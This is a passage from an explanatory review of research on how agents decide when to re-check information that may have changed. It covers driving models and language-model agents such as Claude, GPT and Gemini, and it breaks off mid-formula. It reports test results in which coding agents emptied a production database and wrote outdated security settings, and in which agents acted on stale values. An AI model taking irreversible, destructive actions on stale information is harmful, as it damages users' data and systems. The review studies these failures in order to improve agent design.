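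Johnson and colleagues compared how long each look lasted using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. Individual participants differed from the human average by 1.06, and the simulated driver by 1.60. Without the noise parameter, the simulated driver's divergence rose to 4.43, so priority alone was a poor guide to where and how long people looked. But the researchers chose the parameters to mimic these same driving conditions, so the result does not show how well the model would predict looks on a different road.

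The softmax could help with hazard checks because no task's probability ever falls to zero, so even a task with a very low priority gets an occasional look. However, these looks may be too rare. If a hazard check has a 2% chance of selection every 300 milliseconds, the average wait is 15 seconds, in which a car at 60 km/h travels 250 metres.

### A supervisor that learns when to look back

The simulated driver in that study used priorities that the researchers set. In *Multitasking in Driving as Optimal Adaptation Under Uncertainty*, Jokinen, Kujala and Oulasvirta (2020) instead used reinforcement learning to train an agent to divide its looks between the road and a display in the car.

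The system has three parts. A driving agent learns to steer and receives a negative reward whenever the car is outside its lane. A search agent learns to find a three-letter label on the display. It loses reward for the time it takes to read each label and gains a large reward for finding the right one. A supervisor then learns which of the two should receive new observations. It receives only each agent's current expected return and which agent it last selected, with no view of the road or the display.

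When the supervisor selects the search, the driving agent keeps steering by its own prediction of the car's movement. Its belief about the car's position becomes less certain, so its expected return can fall. The supervisor learns when this fall makes it worth looking back at the road. The time needed to move the eyes between the road and the display discourages constant switching.

Jokinen and colleagues varied the car's speed and the number of labels on the display. They compared the system with 12 people in a driving simulator, who each completed 24 searches under each of the four combinations. Drivers normally look back at the road after each glance at the display, so the number of glances indicates how often they checked the road. The table gives the human results, starting from a baseline of 60 km/h and six labels, and the system's average prediction error across all conditions.

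| Measure | People, baseline | Change at 120 km/h | Change with nine labels | System's average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time per search | 3.2 s | no clear change | +1.1 s | 1.31 s |
| Glances at the display | 1.8 | no clear change | +0.5 | 0.60 |
| Length of a glance | 1.0 s | no clear change | +0.2 s | 0.33 s |
| Variation in lane position | 0.08 m | +0.06 m | +0.03 m | 0.04 m |
| Lane departures | 0.03 | +0.05 | no clear change | 0.04 |

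The simulated driver finished its searches sooner than people did and made fewer glances, so it looked back at the road less often. Its errors were large for some measures, but it correctly predicted which condition would produce the higher value in 52 of 60 comparisons, without being fitted to the human results.

Five of the eight wrong predictions were about lane departures, the only measure in the table that counts a driving failure. The average error of 0.04 is nearly as large as the effect of doubling the speed. Departures were few and varied greatly between participants, which makes them hard for any model to predict. This still matters for hazard checks, because a model can predict ordinary glances fairly well but be unreliable about the rare events that make those glances dangerous.

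With more labels on the display, both the people and the simulated driver made longer glances, and the car wandered more within its lane. The simulated driver's supervisor learned to allow longer glances in training because each switch takes time, so reading several labels in one glance can increase the total reward even though it makes the steering less accurate.

The human participants did not shorten their glances away from the road when the speed doubled, so they travelled twice as far during each glance. In one second, a car travels about 17 metres at 60 km/h and 33 metres at 120 km/h. The simulated road was gently curved and the software controlled the speed, which may have made looking away seem safer than it would be in traffic.

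### Curves and lane-centring assistance

Jokinen, Ebel and Kujala (2025), in *Predicting Multitasking in Manual and Automated Driving with Optimal Supervisory Control*, extended the system to sharper curves, variable speeds and cars with lane-centring assistance, which steers towards the middle of the lane. The driving agent now trains with periods of 0.2 to 5 seconds in which it cannot see the road, and learns from them that growing uncertainty about the car's position leads to lower returns.

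The driving agent receives −1 for every tenth of a second off the road. It also loses reward when its speed is more than 10 km/h above or below the limit, in proportion to the difference. The supervisor's reward is the search reward plus five times the driving reward. The researchers tuned this factor to balance safe driving against fast searching. Moving the eyes between the road and the display takes 0.2 seconds each way. After the eyes return, the driver needs several observations to recover a good estimate of its position.

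The resulting supervisor looks away longer on straight roads than on curves, and longer at low speeds than at high ones. It sometimes looks back too late. In a 14-second sample run, the car goes off the road after about 12 seconds.

Jokinen and colleagues first compared this version of the model with the 12 drivers from the earlier study. It typically mispredicted the number of glances per search by 0.25, but the researchers had adjusted its noise settings using the same data. Its predictions of lane position were less accurate. R², which is 1 when predictions account for all the variation between conditions, was 0.53 for lane position and 0.89 for glance length.

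The researchers then used the same settings to predict glances on real roads. The data came from more than 100 Mercedes-Benz test vehicles and covered 27,676 periods in which a driver used the touchscreen. As the model predicted, real drivers made shorter glances at higher speeds and longer ones with lane-centring assistance. The R² of 0.97 measures how well the model matched this pattern, not how accurately it predicted durations. The model overestimated glance length with the assistance on and underestimated it with the assistance off.

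With the assistance on, the simulated driver looks away for longer because its expected return from driving falls more slowly. This is reasonable in the model, where driving consists only of staying in the lane at the right speed. The model leaves out other traffic and hazards such as a child running into the road, for whom lane-centring assistance does not brake. Longer glances increase the danger from such hazards but do not reduce the reward from which the supervisor learns.

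### When the hazard loses the look

Which task an agent checks can depend heavily on the loss it has learned to expect from missing a change. Suppose a driver can look at only one of three things at the next step: a possible hazard on the road, the car's position in its lane, or a search task on the display. If the driver incurs the full loss from a missed change and none from an observed one, the expected loss from not looking at a task is the probability of a change multiplied by the loss.

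| Task | Probability of a change | Loss if missed | Expected loss | Expected loss if training taught a hazard loss of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road hazard | 0.02 | 500 | 10 | 1 |
| Lane position | 0.3 | 5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Search task | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

An agent that has learned the correct loss checks the hazard first, even though the hazard is by far the least likely to have changed. If the agent has learned a loss of 50 instead, it checks the search task first and the hazard last, although the rule and the road are the same. An agent can easily learn too small a loss, because serious accidents seldom appear in training.

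The estimate of the loss doesn't have to be exact. The agent looks at the hazard as long as the loss it has learned is above 90, since 0.02 × 90 = 1.8. An agent that believes the loss is 100 when it is really 500 still makes the right choice. Errors in the probability have the same effect as errors in the loss. With the correct loss of 500, the agent stops looking at the hazard if it believes the probability is below 0.36%.

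The agent may still look at the hazard later, because the hazard's expected loss grows while the agent watches something else. If the probabilities in the table apply to each step and a change lasts until the agent looks, a probability q grows to 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ after n steps without a look.

With a learned hazard loss of 50, the agent settles into checking the hazard, the lane and the search task in turn, so it checks the hazard every third step. With the correct loss of 500, the expected loss from the hazard reaches 10 after one step, while the expected loss can never exceed 5 for the lane or 2 for the search task. The agent therefore checks the hazard at every step and never looks at the other two.

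An agent that underestimates the loss from a hazard checks it less often, and if the learned loss is low enough, it stops checking altogether. When the agent alternates between the lane and the search task, the one it did not just observe always has an expected loss of at least 1.98. The hazard's expected loss cannot exceed its learned loss, however long it goes unobserved, so the agent never looks at a hazard with a learned loss below 1.98. This includes any hazard that the agent has never encountered and to which it assigns no loss.

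Watching the hazard at every step is also unsatisfactory, because the driver loses track of its lane. A real driver in this position should slow down or abandon the search. The expected-loss rule can only divide the available looks, so the agent needs a separate way to detect when there are too few.

Because the walker learns each task separately, a designer can correct one task's values without retraining the others. If the agent has learned a hazard loss of 50 instead of 500, and the hazard has its own task, multiplying all of that task's values by ten corrects both the looks and the actions. The factor of five in the 2025 driving model increases the importance of speed and lane-keeping together, and changing it would require retraining the supervisor. Neither correction helps with a hazard that never appeared in training, because the agent has no learned loss to scale up.

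### Hazards that no task covers

Researchers built most of these models to explain where people look, so a close match with human gaze does not show that the looking is safe. A model that perfectly reproduced a distracted driver's behavior would also reproduce the driver's accidents. Jokinen and colleagues state that their theory does not imply that multitasking while driving is best or safest. The supervisor allocates its looks well only under the rewards and limits the researchers gave it.

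Those rewards leave out most of what makes a driving hazard serious. The 2025 study lists hazard perception and emergency reactions among the abilities that a full model of a driver would need but its own model lacks. A car that leaves the road loses reward only until it returns, so the supervisor never learns about irreversible losses. One of the walker's tasks is to avoid obstacles, but it can also hit one and keep walking.

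Sprague and colleagues acknowledge that the walker also has no straightforward way to respond to an unplanned event. It changes its list of current tasks at planned points, such as when it reaches a crosswalk. The researchers suggest that each task should check whether its observations match its expectations, and hand over control if they don't. They also recommend a fast response to a few unmistakable signals, such as an approaching object that rapidly grows larger.

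People get some of this protection from peripheral vision, which the one-look-at-a-time models leave out. Peripheral vision shows little detail but covers a wide area without eye movement. Hessels and colleagues cite classic experiments in which blocking it impaired figure skating, discus throwing and slalom skiing more than blocking central vision did. A driver reading a display may notice movement on the road and look up, even though under the expected-loss rule the next look would have gone to the display.

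Sprague and Ballard argue that their rule applies whenever several tasks compete for a sensor, but they tested it only on the simulated walker. None of the agents in these experiments is a language model. A software agent has no equivalent of peripheral vision unless a designer provides one. For the storage agent, this could be an automatic alert whenever somebody attaches a volume. The agent would then have received an alert about the customer database at 14:12, while it was working on another part of the job.

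## Whether language-model agents re-check without being told

Without an alert, the storage agent will find out about the customer database only if it reads volume 7 again. A typical language-model agent can do this at any step, but its software doesn't require it to. To save the database unprompted, the agent must notice that twenty minutes have passed, suspect that somebody may have started using the volume, read the attachments again, and change its plan because of the result. If each step succeeds 80% of the time when the earlier ones have succeeded, the agent saves the database only about 41% of the time.

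An agent that habitually reads every volume just before deleting it can get the right result without knowing how much time has passed or suspecting that the volume has changed. The result alone therefore doesn't show whether a successful agent took account of the time, or where an unsuccessful one failed. Researchers have mostly tested these abilities separately, on different models and tasks, so nobody can multiply their results into a single success rate.

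### Registering that time has passed

A language model has no built-in clock, so it usually needs time stamps from the software to notice a gap between messages. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) tested whether models account for such gaps when the context includes the time.

The TicToc dataset contains 1,864 conversations between a user and an agent with tools, in 76 scenarios. The information hardly ever changes in some scenarios, such as archived records, but can change within seconds in others, such as stock trading. After the agent has looked something up or carried out a request, the user asks a question, such as whether a flight booking still holds. The agent can answer from the earlier result or call a tool again.

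Cheng and colleagues made three versions of each conversation that differ only in how much time passes before the last question. At least five people judged whether the agent should call a tool or answer directly in each of the 5,592 samples, or indicated which way they leaned if they were unsure. The researchers kept the 3,016 samples on which the annotators were confident. The annotators wanted a tool call in 1,112 of these samples and a direct answer in the other 1,904.

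The score for a model is the average of two percentages:

alignment = ½ × (% of tool calls made where people wanted one + % of direct answers given where people wanted one)

An agent that always calls a tool scores 50%, and so does one that never calls a tool or one that decides at random.

Of the 18 models tested, the best scored just above 55% without time stamps. This is unsurprising because the three versions of a conversation are identical without them, although people may want different responses to each. With a time stamp on every message, no model scored above 65%. A model would score 65% if it made 80% of the tool calls people wanted but gave only 50% of the direct answers they wanted.

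Time stamps made most models call tools more often in both groups, including the cases where people thought the old result was still good enough. Models also called tools more often in longer conversations, with or without time stamps. Cheng and colleagues suggest that models may be using the number of messages as a rough measure of how old a result is. This would mislead the storage agent if it spent the twenty minutes waiting for one slow command, which adds only one result to its context.

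Time seldom seems to enter the models' reasoning. Six Qwen3 models wrote out their reasoning before responding, and fewer than 4% of these texts contained a time stamp, while between 9% and 16% contained any word related to time. Telling the models how much time had passed, so that they didn't have to calculate it, helped little. A general reminder that the environment might change and that they should be aware of the elapsed time also helped little. Example rules for when to call a tool substantially improved the scores of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini but had little effect on most of the other models.

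Training worked much better. When Cheng and colleagues trained several open models of at most 8 billion parameters on about two-thirds of the samples, the models' alignment rose sharply on scenarios that were not in the training data.

These scores measure agreement with people, not whether the old result was wrong, because nothing behind the conversations changes. The labels also don't record how much a mistake would harm the user, which affects the right choice under the re-check rule. The researchers left out the 46% of samples on which people were less certain, which removed the closest decisions. The models are from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

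*ChronoState* (Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues, 2026) examined whether a small model can learn to combine elapsed time with other facts. The prompt describes a situation, such as a stored copy of data that expires after a certain period. The software feeds the number of elapsed seconds directly into the model's internal layers instead of writing it in the prompt. After training, the model chose the right action 93% of the time, compared with 55% without the time signal. Similar training with written time stamps gave a higher accuracy of 99%. Accuracy fell to 51% on a type of task that the researchers had left out of the training.

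Siavoshian and colleagues recommend ordinary code for simple expiry checks and don't claim that the model keeps track of time by itself. Their prompts include the relevant limits, such as how long a stored copy remains valid. A list of attachments has no expiry time, so the storage agent has to judge for itself how likely the list is to have changed.

### Suspecting that something has changed

Researchers can't observe suspicion directly. Instead, they change the environment during a task and record how often the agent looks.

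Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, had five models play a game on a grid. The agent must collect three key fragments and leave through a door, but sees only the 25 cells around it. It can use energy to scan a wider area or reveal hidden cells. Hazards spread to neighbouring cells, and the conditions for movement can change every 25 steps. One model, Qwen3, won almost no games. The other four, from the GPT-5 and Gemini 3 families, did most of their scanning and revealing in the first few steps, then spent nearly all their time moving.

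Looking most at the start is reasonable because the agent knows least then, and many of these early looks were first looks at unknown cells, not re-checks. But the agent's information about distant cells keeps going out of date, so a wider look can become worthwhile again later. The agents instead used wider looks less and less, until they almost never used them, although the free view of nearby cells may have made up for some of the lost information.

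*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) measured re-checks more directly and included models as recent as GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The agent must work out a hidden rule that determines which of four actions is best in each case. Before deciding on a batch of cases, it can try cases of its own and see the results. Partway through, the rule changes without notice. One factor stops mattering, another takes its place, and the effect of a third reverses. The researchers counted how many of its earlier trials each agent repeated after the change.

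GPT-6 Luna repeated fewer than one trial per episode on average and scored only 10 out of 100 for identifying what had changed. GPT-6 Sol repeated 7 trials and scored 48, while Gemini 3.8 Flash repeated 10 and scored 64. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash repeated the most, 16, but scored only 45 and chose worse actions than GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Repeating an old trial helps only if the agent picks one whose result the change affected and draws the right conclusion from the new result.

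After each batch of decisions, the agents in this test learned how well their choices had worked, so they could detect the change from a falling score. The storage agent gets no such warning about volume 7, because its first sign of trouble may come after the deletion.

### Going back to the source

Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026), in *EnvOS*, built a test that closely resembles the volume 7 case. The agents use a browser to work in a simulated workplace that includes a clinic's booking site, an insurance system, mail and a calendar.

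In every run, the agent opens a page that shows a value it will need. When it later requests a page of the booking or approval form, the application changes the stored value once, without announcing it. The original page then shows the new value, so the agent could discover the change by revisiting that page once. Before testing any model, Kadu and colleagues ran scripts to confirm that the change happened at the right moment and that an agent could still complete the task. They scored each run by the record the agent created, not by what it reported.

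In the clinic task, the agent must book an appointment that fits the information in the mail and calendar, and the location of a session changes. At the confirmation step, the site shows one of three things: nothing extra, a reminder to verify the session and a link to the session's page, or the same reminder and link plus the current location.

In the insurance task, the limit in a policy changes before the agent approves a claim. The correct amount is

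approved amount = min(claim − deductible, current limit)

Suppose a claim is for 900, the deductible is 100, and the limit drops from 1,000 to 600 after the agent has read it. The agent should approve 600, but if it relies on the old limit it will approve 800. At the approval step, the system either shows nothing extra or shows the current policy again.

The table gives the number of successful runs. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 are Anthropic models, and Gemini 3.1 Pro is Google's.

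| Task and model | Nothing shown | Reminder and link | Current value shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic booking, Opus 5 | 0 of 16 | 2 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Claim approval, Opus 5 | 10 of 10 | not tested | 10 of 10 |
| Claim approval, Sonnet 5 | 1 of 10 | not tested | 9 of 10 |
| Claim approval, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 10 | not tested | 5 of 10 |

Opus 5 was able to book the right appointment when the site showed the new location, but when it received only the reminder, it followed the link in 1 of 16 runs. Its main difficulty was therefore getting the new information rather than using it. However, showing the location also shortened the task, and Kadu and colleagues point out that this may account for part of the gain, since each run was limited to 48 actions. They also had no matching runs in which the location stayed the same and the site showed nothing extra, so some of the 16 failures may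 have had other causes.

In the insurance task, Opus 5 requested the policy again after the change in all ten unaided runs. Sonnet 5 did so in one and used the old limit in the other nine. When the approval step showed the current policy, Sonnet 5 requested it again in eight of ten runs, perhaps because the display contradicted what it had read earlier.

The two tasks are hard to compare because their instructions differ. The insurance instructions refer to the policy in force at the time of approval, which hints that timing matters. The clinic instructions contain no such hint. The hint may have encouraged Opus 5 to check, so its ten re-checks were not entirely unprompted. But Sonnet 5 seldom checked when working on the same insurance claims, so such a hint isn't enough for every model.

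### How much the small samples can support

With so few runs, even the extreme results leave the true success rates uncertain. Zero successes in 16 runs is compatible with a true rate as high as about 20%, and 10 successes in 10 runs is compatible with a rate as low as about 70%.

The comparisons between conditions are more informative because every condition used the same set of bookings or claims. Kadu and colleagues applied a sign test, which counts only the cases where the two conditions gave different results. If the display made no difference, each of these cases would be equally likely to favour either condition. Showing the location succeeded where the reminder failed in 13 cases, and the opposite never happened. The probability of such a one-sided result by chance is

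p = 2 × 0.5¹³ ≈ 0.0002

For Sonnet 5, eight insurance claims favoured showing the policy and none favoured hiding it (p ≈ 0.008). For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the count was five to none (p ≈ 0.06). Five cases can't bring p below the usual threshold of 0.05, even if they all point the same way. In the clinic task, the reminder produced only two more successes than showing nothing, which could easily be chance. Kadu and colleagues don't conclude that reminders are useless, since the test was too small to rule out a moderate benefit.

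*EnvOS* also reports several such tests, which raises the risk of a false positive. If a researcher runs 12 independent tests of effects that don't exist, there is about a 46% chance that at least one gives a p-value below 0.05. When Kadu and colleagues corrected for all 12 of their main tests, the clinic result remained strong, with a p-value of about 0.003, but the p-value for Sonnet 5 rose to about 0.08. They had registered the individual tests in advance but chose this set of 12 after seeing the insurance results. The improvement for Sonnet 5 is probably real, but it needs to be replicated in a larger study.

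The table does not support a ranking of the models because Gemini 3.1 Pro received its screenshots in a different way from the Claude models, and the clinic test of Sonnet 5 was still incomplete at its cutoff. The scoring software also accepted as clean 12 of 39 deliberately corrupted run records produced by another AI agent, although Kadu and colleagues dispute some of the answers that the agent had marked as correct.

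### Coding agents that reuse an old value

*When your coding agent acts on a fact that has already changed* (Rapoport, 2026) describes a similar test of Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Rapoport works for Backslash Security, which sells security software for AI agents. In each run, the agent reads a configuration file. The file then changes without the agent being notified, as happens when a developer edits it or switches to another version of the code. Next, the agent receives a routine request that depends on the changed value.

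In the most serious case, the file names the development database at first and the production database after the switch. The user then asks the agent to clean up the test environment, and one of the four chores is to run a script that empties whichever database the file names. Rapoport used simple text files as databases, so no real data was at risk.

The table shows how many of 12 runs relied on the old value.

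| What changed | Error | Sonnet 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody turned on a login requirement | Wrote production settings with logins turned off | 10 | 10 |
| Somebody replaced a leaked secret key | Put the old key in a script | 0 | 12 |
| The database moved to a new address | Wrote the old address | 11 | 1 |
| The file named the production database | Emptied the production database | 10 | 5 |

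In total, the agents relied on the old value in 59 of 96 runs. In control runs, where the value didn't change, they never wrote a wrong value. Claude Code stops an agent from overwriting a file that has changed since the agent read it, but this safeguard didn't help here because the agent copied a value from one file into another or ran a script.

The exceptions show that an agent can re-check without any prompting. Opus 5 wrote the new address in 11 of 12 runs, presumably because it had read the file again. Before the cleanup, it re-read the configuration in seven runs, saw that the file now named the production database, and stopped. In the other five runs, it emptied the database, noticed the mistake and restored the file from version control. A live database normally couldn't be restored this way because it isn't under version control.

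Sonnet 5 never copied the old key, though not because it re-checked. In eight runs it wrote a script that reads the key each time it runs, so the script doesn't depend on the agent's old observation. In the other four, it proposed an approach and asked before writing anything.

Neither model's behaviour matches the re-check rule, which calls for particular care before an irreversible action. Opus 5 avoided the old value more often when writing an address, which is easy to correct, than when emptying a database. Sonnet 5 emptied the production database as often as it copied the outdated login setting. The comparison is rough, since the tasks differ in other ways and Rapoport acknowledges that the rates vary between batches. Still, these runs give no sign that the models reliably checked more when a mistake would do more damage.

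Backslash has a commercial interest in results that make coding agents look unsafe, so the failure rates need independent confirmation. Opus 5's successful checks are somewhat more credible because they are contrary to that interest. They also fit the results from the simulated workplace, where Opus 5 re-checked every insurance policy but never booked the right clinic appointment without help. A designer can't assume that an agent that checks in one task will check in another.

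### Acting on what the agent finds

An agent that reads volume 7 again still has to change its plan if the result calls for it. Opus 5 usually did so when it was shown the new value. It booked the right appointment in 15 of 16 runs when the site showed the location, and it stopped the cleanup in all seven runs in which it re-read the configuration first. But Gemini 3.1 Pro failed half of its claims even when the system showed it the current policy.

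In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at agents that receive an observation and ignore it. Their main test environment was ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. In one example, the agent sees a knife on a table, then reasons that it still needs to find a knife and goes off to search.

To estimate what an agent believes, the researchers add a yes-or-no question to its history, such as whether the key is in the box, and compare the scores that the model assigns to the two answers:

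belief value = y × [(yes score − no score, with the history) − (yes score − no score, without it)]

Here y is 1 if the true answer is "yes" and −1 if it is "no". Subtracting the second difference removes any general tendency to answer that question with "yes" or "no". The belief value is positive when the model leans towards the true answer and negative when it leans towards the false one.

Wang and colleagues applied this measure to 100 cases in which trained agents had ignored an observation. Before the agent acted, its belief value was near zero. After it acted, but before it saw the result, the value became strongly negative, meaning the agent had already formed a wrong expectation of what the action would do. The observation then raised the value slightly but left it negative. The researchers call this *belief inertia*.

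When the researchers added a description of the true state to the agent's history, the belief value became positive and the agent completed more tasks. This suggests that the wrong belief was an important cause of the failures. But the description may also have contained more information than the observation the agent had ignored, which could explain some of the improvement. The researchers selected the 100 cases because the agents had ignored something, so the results don't show how often agents do this.

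As a remedy, they had agents write down what they expected an action to do, compare this with what they observed and then update a written summary of the situation. With DeepSeek V3.2, a large model they did not train further, success rates rose by 0.7 to 8 percentage points. With two small models they trained to follow the procedure, rates rose by 1.5 to 32 points. A storage agent could use the same method by writing "no attachments expected" before it re-reads volume 7. A listing that shows the customer database would then clearly contradict its prediction.

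### Information that an agent has but doesn't apply

New information can also reach an agent long before it matters, and without any mention of the old fact it makes outdated. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with memories of conversations. For example, a user says they cycle to work every day, and months later mentions a broken leg. An assistant that then plans the user's commute shouldn't recommend cycling, even though the user never said they had stopped.

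The test has 400 such scenarios, each with three questions. The first asks directly whether the old fact still holds. The second asks for help that depends on the present situation, such as a commuting plan. The third is worded as if the old fact were still true, for example by requesting a maintenance schedule for the bicycle the user rides every day.

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the nine language models, with 55.2% correct overall. When the new information concerned the same fact as the old, such as where the user lives, it answered 92% of the direct questions correctly, gave suitable help in 71% of cases and rejected the false assumption in only 30%. When a change in something else made the old fact outdated, as with the broken leg, the three figures fell to 69%, 55% and 14%.

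All the necessary information was already in the conversation, so these were not failures to re-check. They matter to re-checking because instructions often contain similar assumptions. If a user asks the storage agent to delete "the unused volume 7", the request implies that the volume is still unused. The agent may then delete it despite having already received information that the volume is in use.

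Chao and colleagues also built a memory system that decides which older memories are no longer valid as new information arrives. It raised the overall score of GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, from 8.7% to 68%. Most of the gain came from questions about the old fact and from rejecting false assumptions. The system gave suitable help in only 32% of cases with a direct change and 43% of cases with an indirect one.

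### Keeping an update for the next task

An agent that works on many tasks in the same environment often saves notes about how the environment works, and it has to correct them when the environment changes. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents*, tested this with 20 models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. The agents worked through series of 16 to 32 tasks in 18 simulated applications, such as ticket sales and hospital appointments. Across the series, the researchers made 26 unannounced changes, such as moving a resource or changing which rule applied. They also limited the agents' resources, so an agent could not look everything up again for each task.

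Even the newest models did much worse when a change first affected a task. Gemini 4 Argon averaged 81 out of 100 across all tasks but only 50 on the first task affected by each change. GPT-6 Astra dropped from 78 to 42, and Claude Opus 5.5 from 75 to 47. Some of these tasks may have been harder for other reasons, but the agents also scored lower on average after each change than before it.

The agents interacted more when something had changed. Across all models, they averaged 10.7 rounds of tool use per task before a change and 12.7 on the first affected task. But after that task, no model had correctly recorded more than 38% of the necessary updates in its notes. This figure somewhat exaggerates how much they missed, since the first affected task didn't always reveal everything that was new.

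Huang and colleagues also looked at cases where an agent's notes had been correct before the change. On average, the notes contained 21% of the new information after the first affected task and 65% after the fourth. The agents kept about 90% of the notes that were still valid, so they were much better at keeping correct information than at replacing outdated information. An agent can complete a task by finding a file in its new location but leave the old location in its notes, so it has to discover the change again the next time it needs the file.

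## What language-model agents check when they cannot check everything

An agent handling twenty volumes may be unable to reread them all before it acts, for example because its designer gave it a *verification budget*, a fixed number of checks it can make before deciding. Another agent may be free to check anything but have so much other work in its context that it never does. The first agent needs to choose its checks well, while the second needs to remember to check.

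### Six memories and two checks

*When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested how language models use a limited number of checks. The agent makes marketing decisions for an invented software company and inherits six one-line memories from earlier agents. One is a warning not to repeat a discount that attracted new customers but reduced renewals. Each memory links to a source record in an archive, and the agent can open two of these records. Three days later, a competitor cuts its prices for the second time, which makes a discount tempting. The agent must then choose one of five actions without checking anything else.

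In half the runs, the advice is out of date. The archive contains a newer record showing that the drop in renewals was an analysis error and that the discount was approved as a response to price competition. Nobody has updated the memory, but an agent that opens the memory's source record automatically receives the newer one too.

The main test used six models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents always used both checks, but when the memory stated the prohibition, they opened its source record in only 20% of 900 runs, compared with the 33% expected from picking two records at random. In the 150 runs where the advice was out of date and the agents chose their own checks, they followed the old advice 116 times. They used the new information and offered the discount in all 32 runs in which they opened the record, but offered it in only 2 of the 118 runs in which they didn't.

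The models behind these averages differed widely. In these 150 runs, Opus 5 never opened the record, while Claude Sonnet 5 opened it about three-quarters of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 never opened it either, but always opened the equivalent record in one version of a test about choosing a supplier. Opus 5 was similarly inconsistent between the clinic and insurance tasks in *EnvOS*.

### What happens when one check moves

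In other runs, the archive replaced one of the agent's two choices with the record on the discount. The table shows how often the agents' decisions matched the newest record.

| Test | Agents chose both checks | One check moved to the outdated memory |
|---|---|---|
| Main test | 34 of 150 | 145 of 150 |
| Same test, new wording | 38 of 150 | 147 of 150 |
| Choosing a supplier | 36 of 150 | 146 of 150 |
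| Main test, conditions run in random order | 24 of 150 | 145 of 150 |
| Ten other models | 92 of 250 | 247 of 250 |

The supplier figures come from a corrected run. In the original run, the supply contract expired in three days but the new supplier needed six weeks to start, so some agents had a good reason not to switch. Moving the check still raised correct decisions from 38 to 130.

The improvement depended on what the record contained. When the record confirmed the old advice, moving the check made little difference. Agents made the right decision in 149 of 150 runs without the move and in all 150 with it. In the test with a random order, Nakayashiki also had the archive add an unrelated record to the results, while keeping the discount record if the agent had requested it. Agents then made the right decision in 35 of 150 runs, compared with 24 when they chose both checks.

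This intervention measures how much better an agent could do with the same two checks. A designer can't use it to schedule checks because it requires knowing in advance which memory is out of date, and a designer who knew that could correct the memory without a check. The archive also returned the crucial record first, which may have made the agent attend to it more.

### Outdated prohibitions and missed hazards

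The agents may have been reasonable not to check the prohibition when they chose their checks. In the runs with outdated advice, none of them was planning to offer a discount at that point, and the instructions described the memories as generally reliable. Nakayashiki had earlier found that agents mostly check the memories that support their current plan. Under the value formula, checking a prohibition that the agent intends to obey can only recover a missed gain, so the check is worth little if prohibitions rarely lapse. Nakayashiki acknowledges that the experiment doesn't show that the agents chose irrationally, or how often such advice goes out of date in real use.

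The resulting error is also one of too much caution, unlike deleting a volume that is in use. Another version of the test is closer to a missed hazard, because the memory contains praise for the discount but omits the prohibition, which is still valid and appears in the source record. Agents opened the record in about two-thirds of these runs, but offered the prohibited discount in 32 of 150. They never offered it when the archive always returned the record.

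In further runs, the archive replaced one of the agent's choices with a random unrelated record, which sometimes meant discarding the discount record. Agents then went against the valid advice 58 times in 150. This suggests that losing a relevant check leads to more harmful decisions. But the memory was incomplete from the start, so the experiment doesn't show how agents handle a permission that was once correct but is now out of date.

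### Telling agents which memories to check

Nakayashiki also tried a remedy that doesn't require knowing which memory is outdated, adding a sentence that told agents to prefer memories that state a limit on one of the available actions. Three of the six memories now contained a prohibition, but only the one about the discount was out of date. With two checks, agents given this rule opened the discount record in 99.7% of runs, and their correct decisions rose from 16 to 150 of 150. When the archive returned the record automatically, 149 decisions were correct. A similar sentence that told agents to prefer the oldest memories made no difference.

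The rule directs agents to prohibitions better than it helps them find the outdated one. An agent that picked two of the three prohibitions at random would include the outdated one two-thirds of the time. With a single check, the rule raised the share of runs in which agents opened the discount record from 0.3% to 43.7%, compared with 33% for a random choice among the prohibitions. Individual models ranged from 12% to 96%.

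Showing the age of the evidence was less successful. In a separate experiment, Nakayashiki put the date of the latest source record beside every memory. Three of the six memories had newer records, including the one about the discount. Agents opened the discount record in 19% of runs without the dates and 15% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. They more often opened another memory's newer record, which only confirmed what the memory already said. A date shows that new evidence exists, but not whether it matters to the decision. The agents may also have ignored the dates because their instructions said that the archive would return the original record.

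A larger budget had a much clearer effect.

| Checks allowed | Agents opened the discount record | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 17% |
| 2 | 17% | 33% |
| 3 | 42% | 50% |
| 4 | 89% | 67% |

The agents evidently considered the prohibition worth checking but gave other memories priority. Moving one check to the discount record raised the rate of correct decisions by 77 percentage points when agents were allowed two checks, 54 with three and only 11 with four. When reads take little time and few resources, as they usually do for a storage agent, allowing more of them may be simpler than teaching the agent which ones to choose.

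The one-sentence rule could be harmful if a designer used it to prevent irreversible mistakes. Suppose a storage agent can make only one check, and it remembers that volume 2 is under a legal hold and that volume 7 is unused. If there is a 30% chance that the hold has ended and deleting the volume would save 10, checking volume 2 is worth 3. If there is a 2% chance that volume 7 is in use and a mistaken deletion would lose 1,000, checking volume 7 is worth 9.8. Under the rule, the agent checks volume 2, because the memory about volume 7 states no limit. Before a deletion, the agent should instead check the facts that make the deletion seem safe.

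### A price for every check

*ERRAND*, the scheduler by Wu and colleagues, takes the choice of checks away from the language model. The agent starts with a set of notes about its environment, each of which can go out of date. Checking a note uses actions that the agent could spend on its tasks. At each step, the scheduler works as follows:

1. The agent does its ordinary work, and the software compares anything it observes along the way with the notes. This evidence is free.
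2. For facts that the agent did not observe, the software updates the probability that each note is out of date.
3. The software calculates the value per action of checking each note relevant to the current task.
4. If the highest value exceeds a threshold, the agent makes that check. Otherwise it continues with its task.
5. The threshold rises when the agent uses up its allowance for checks and falls when it has allowance to spare, but never below a minimum.

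The value per action is

V · u · min(τ, T − t) · ξ / c

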